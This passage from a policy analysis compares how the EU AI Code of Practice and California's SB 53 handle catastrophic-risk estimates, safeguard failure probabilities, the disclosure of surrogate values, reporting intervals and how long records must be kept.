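Neither set of rules requires a failure probability for each safeguard, so a developer could comply with both without revealing that a surrogate dominates its estimate. The EU Code comes closer to requiring the record described above. Its safety margin must allow for safeguards "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", the uncertainty a conservative surrogate is meant to cover. Developers must also describe their safeguards' limitations and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A zero-credit run would supply part of that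 comparison.

If the risk isn't acceptable, signatories must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and reassess the risk. Developers generally have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, so six months is a convenient time limit for a surrogate.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't specify how low the probability must be, so the analyst has no limit from the law to test against.

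The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presents a surrogate as a measured value could be misleading its readers and taking a legal risk.

The EU Code also requires developers to keep descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after releasing the model. Under California's rules, developers who publish a redacted document must keep the unredacted version for five years. When a measurement replaces a surrogate, the old surrogate should stay in the file, because a reviewer will need both values to see why the total fell.
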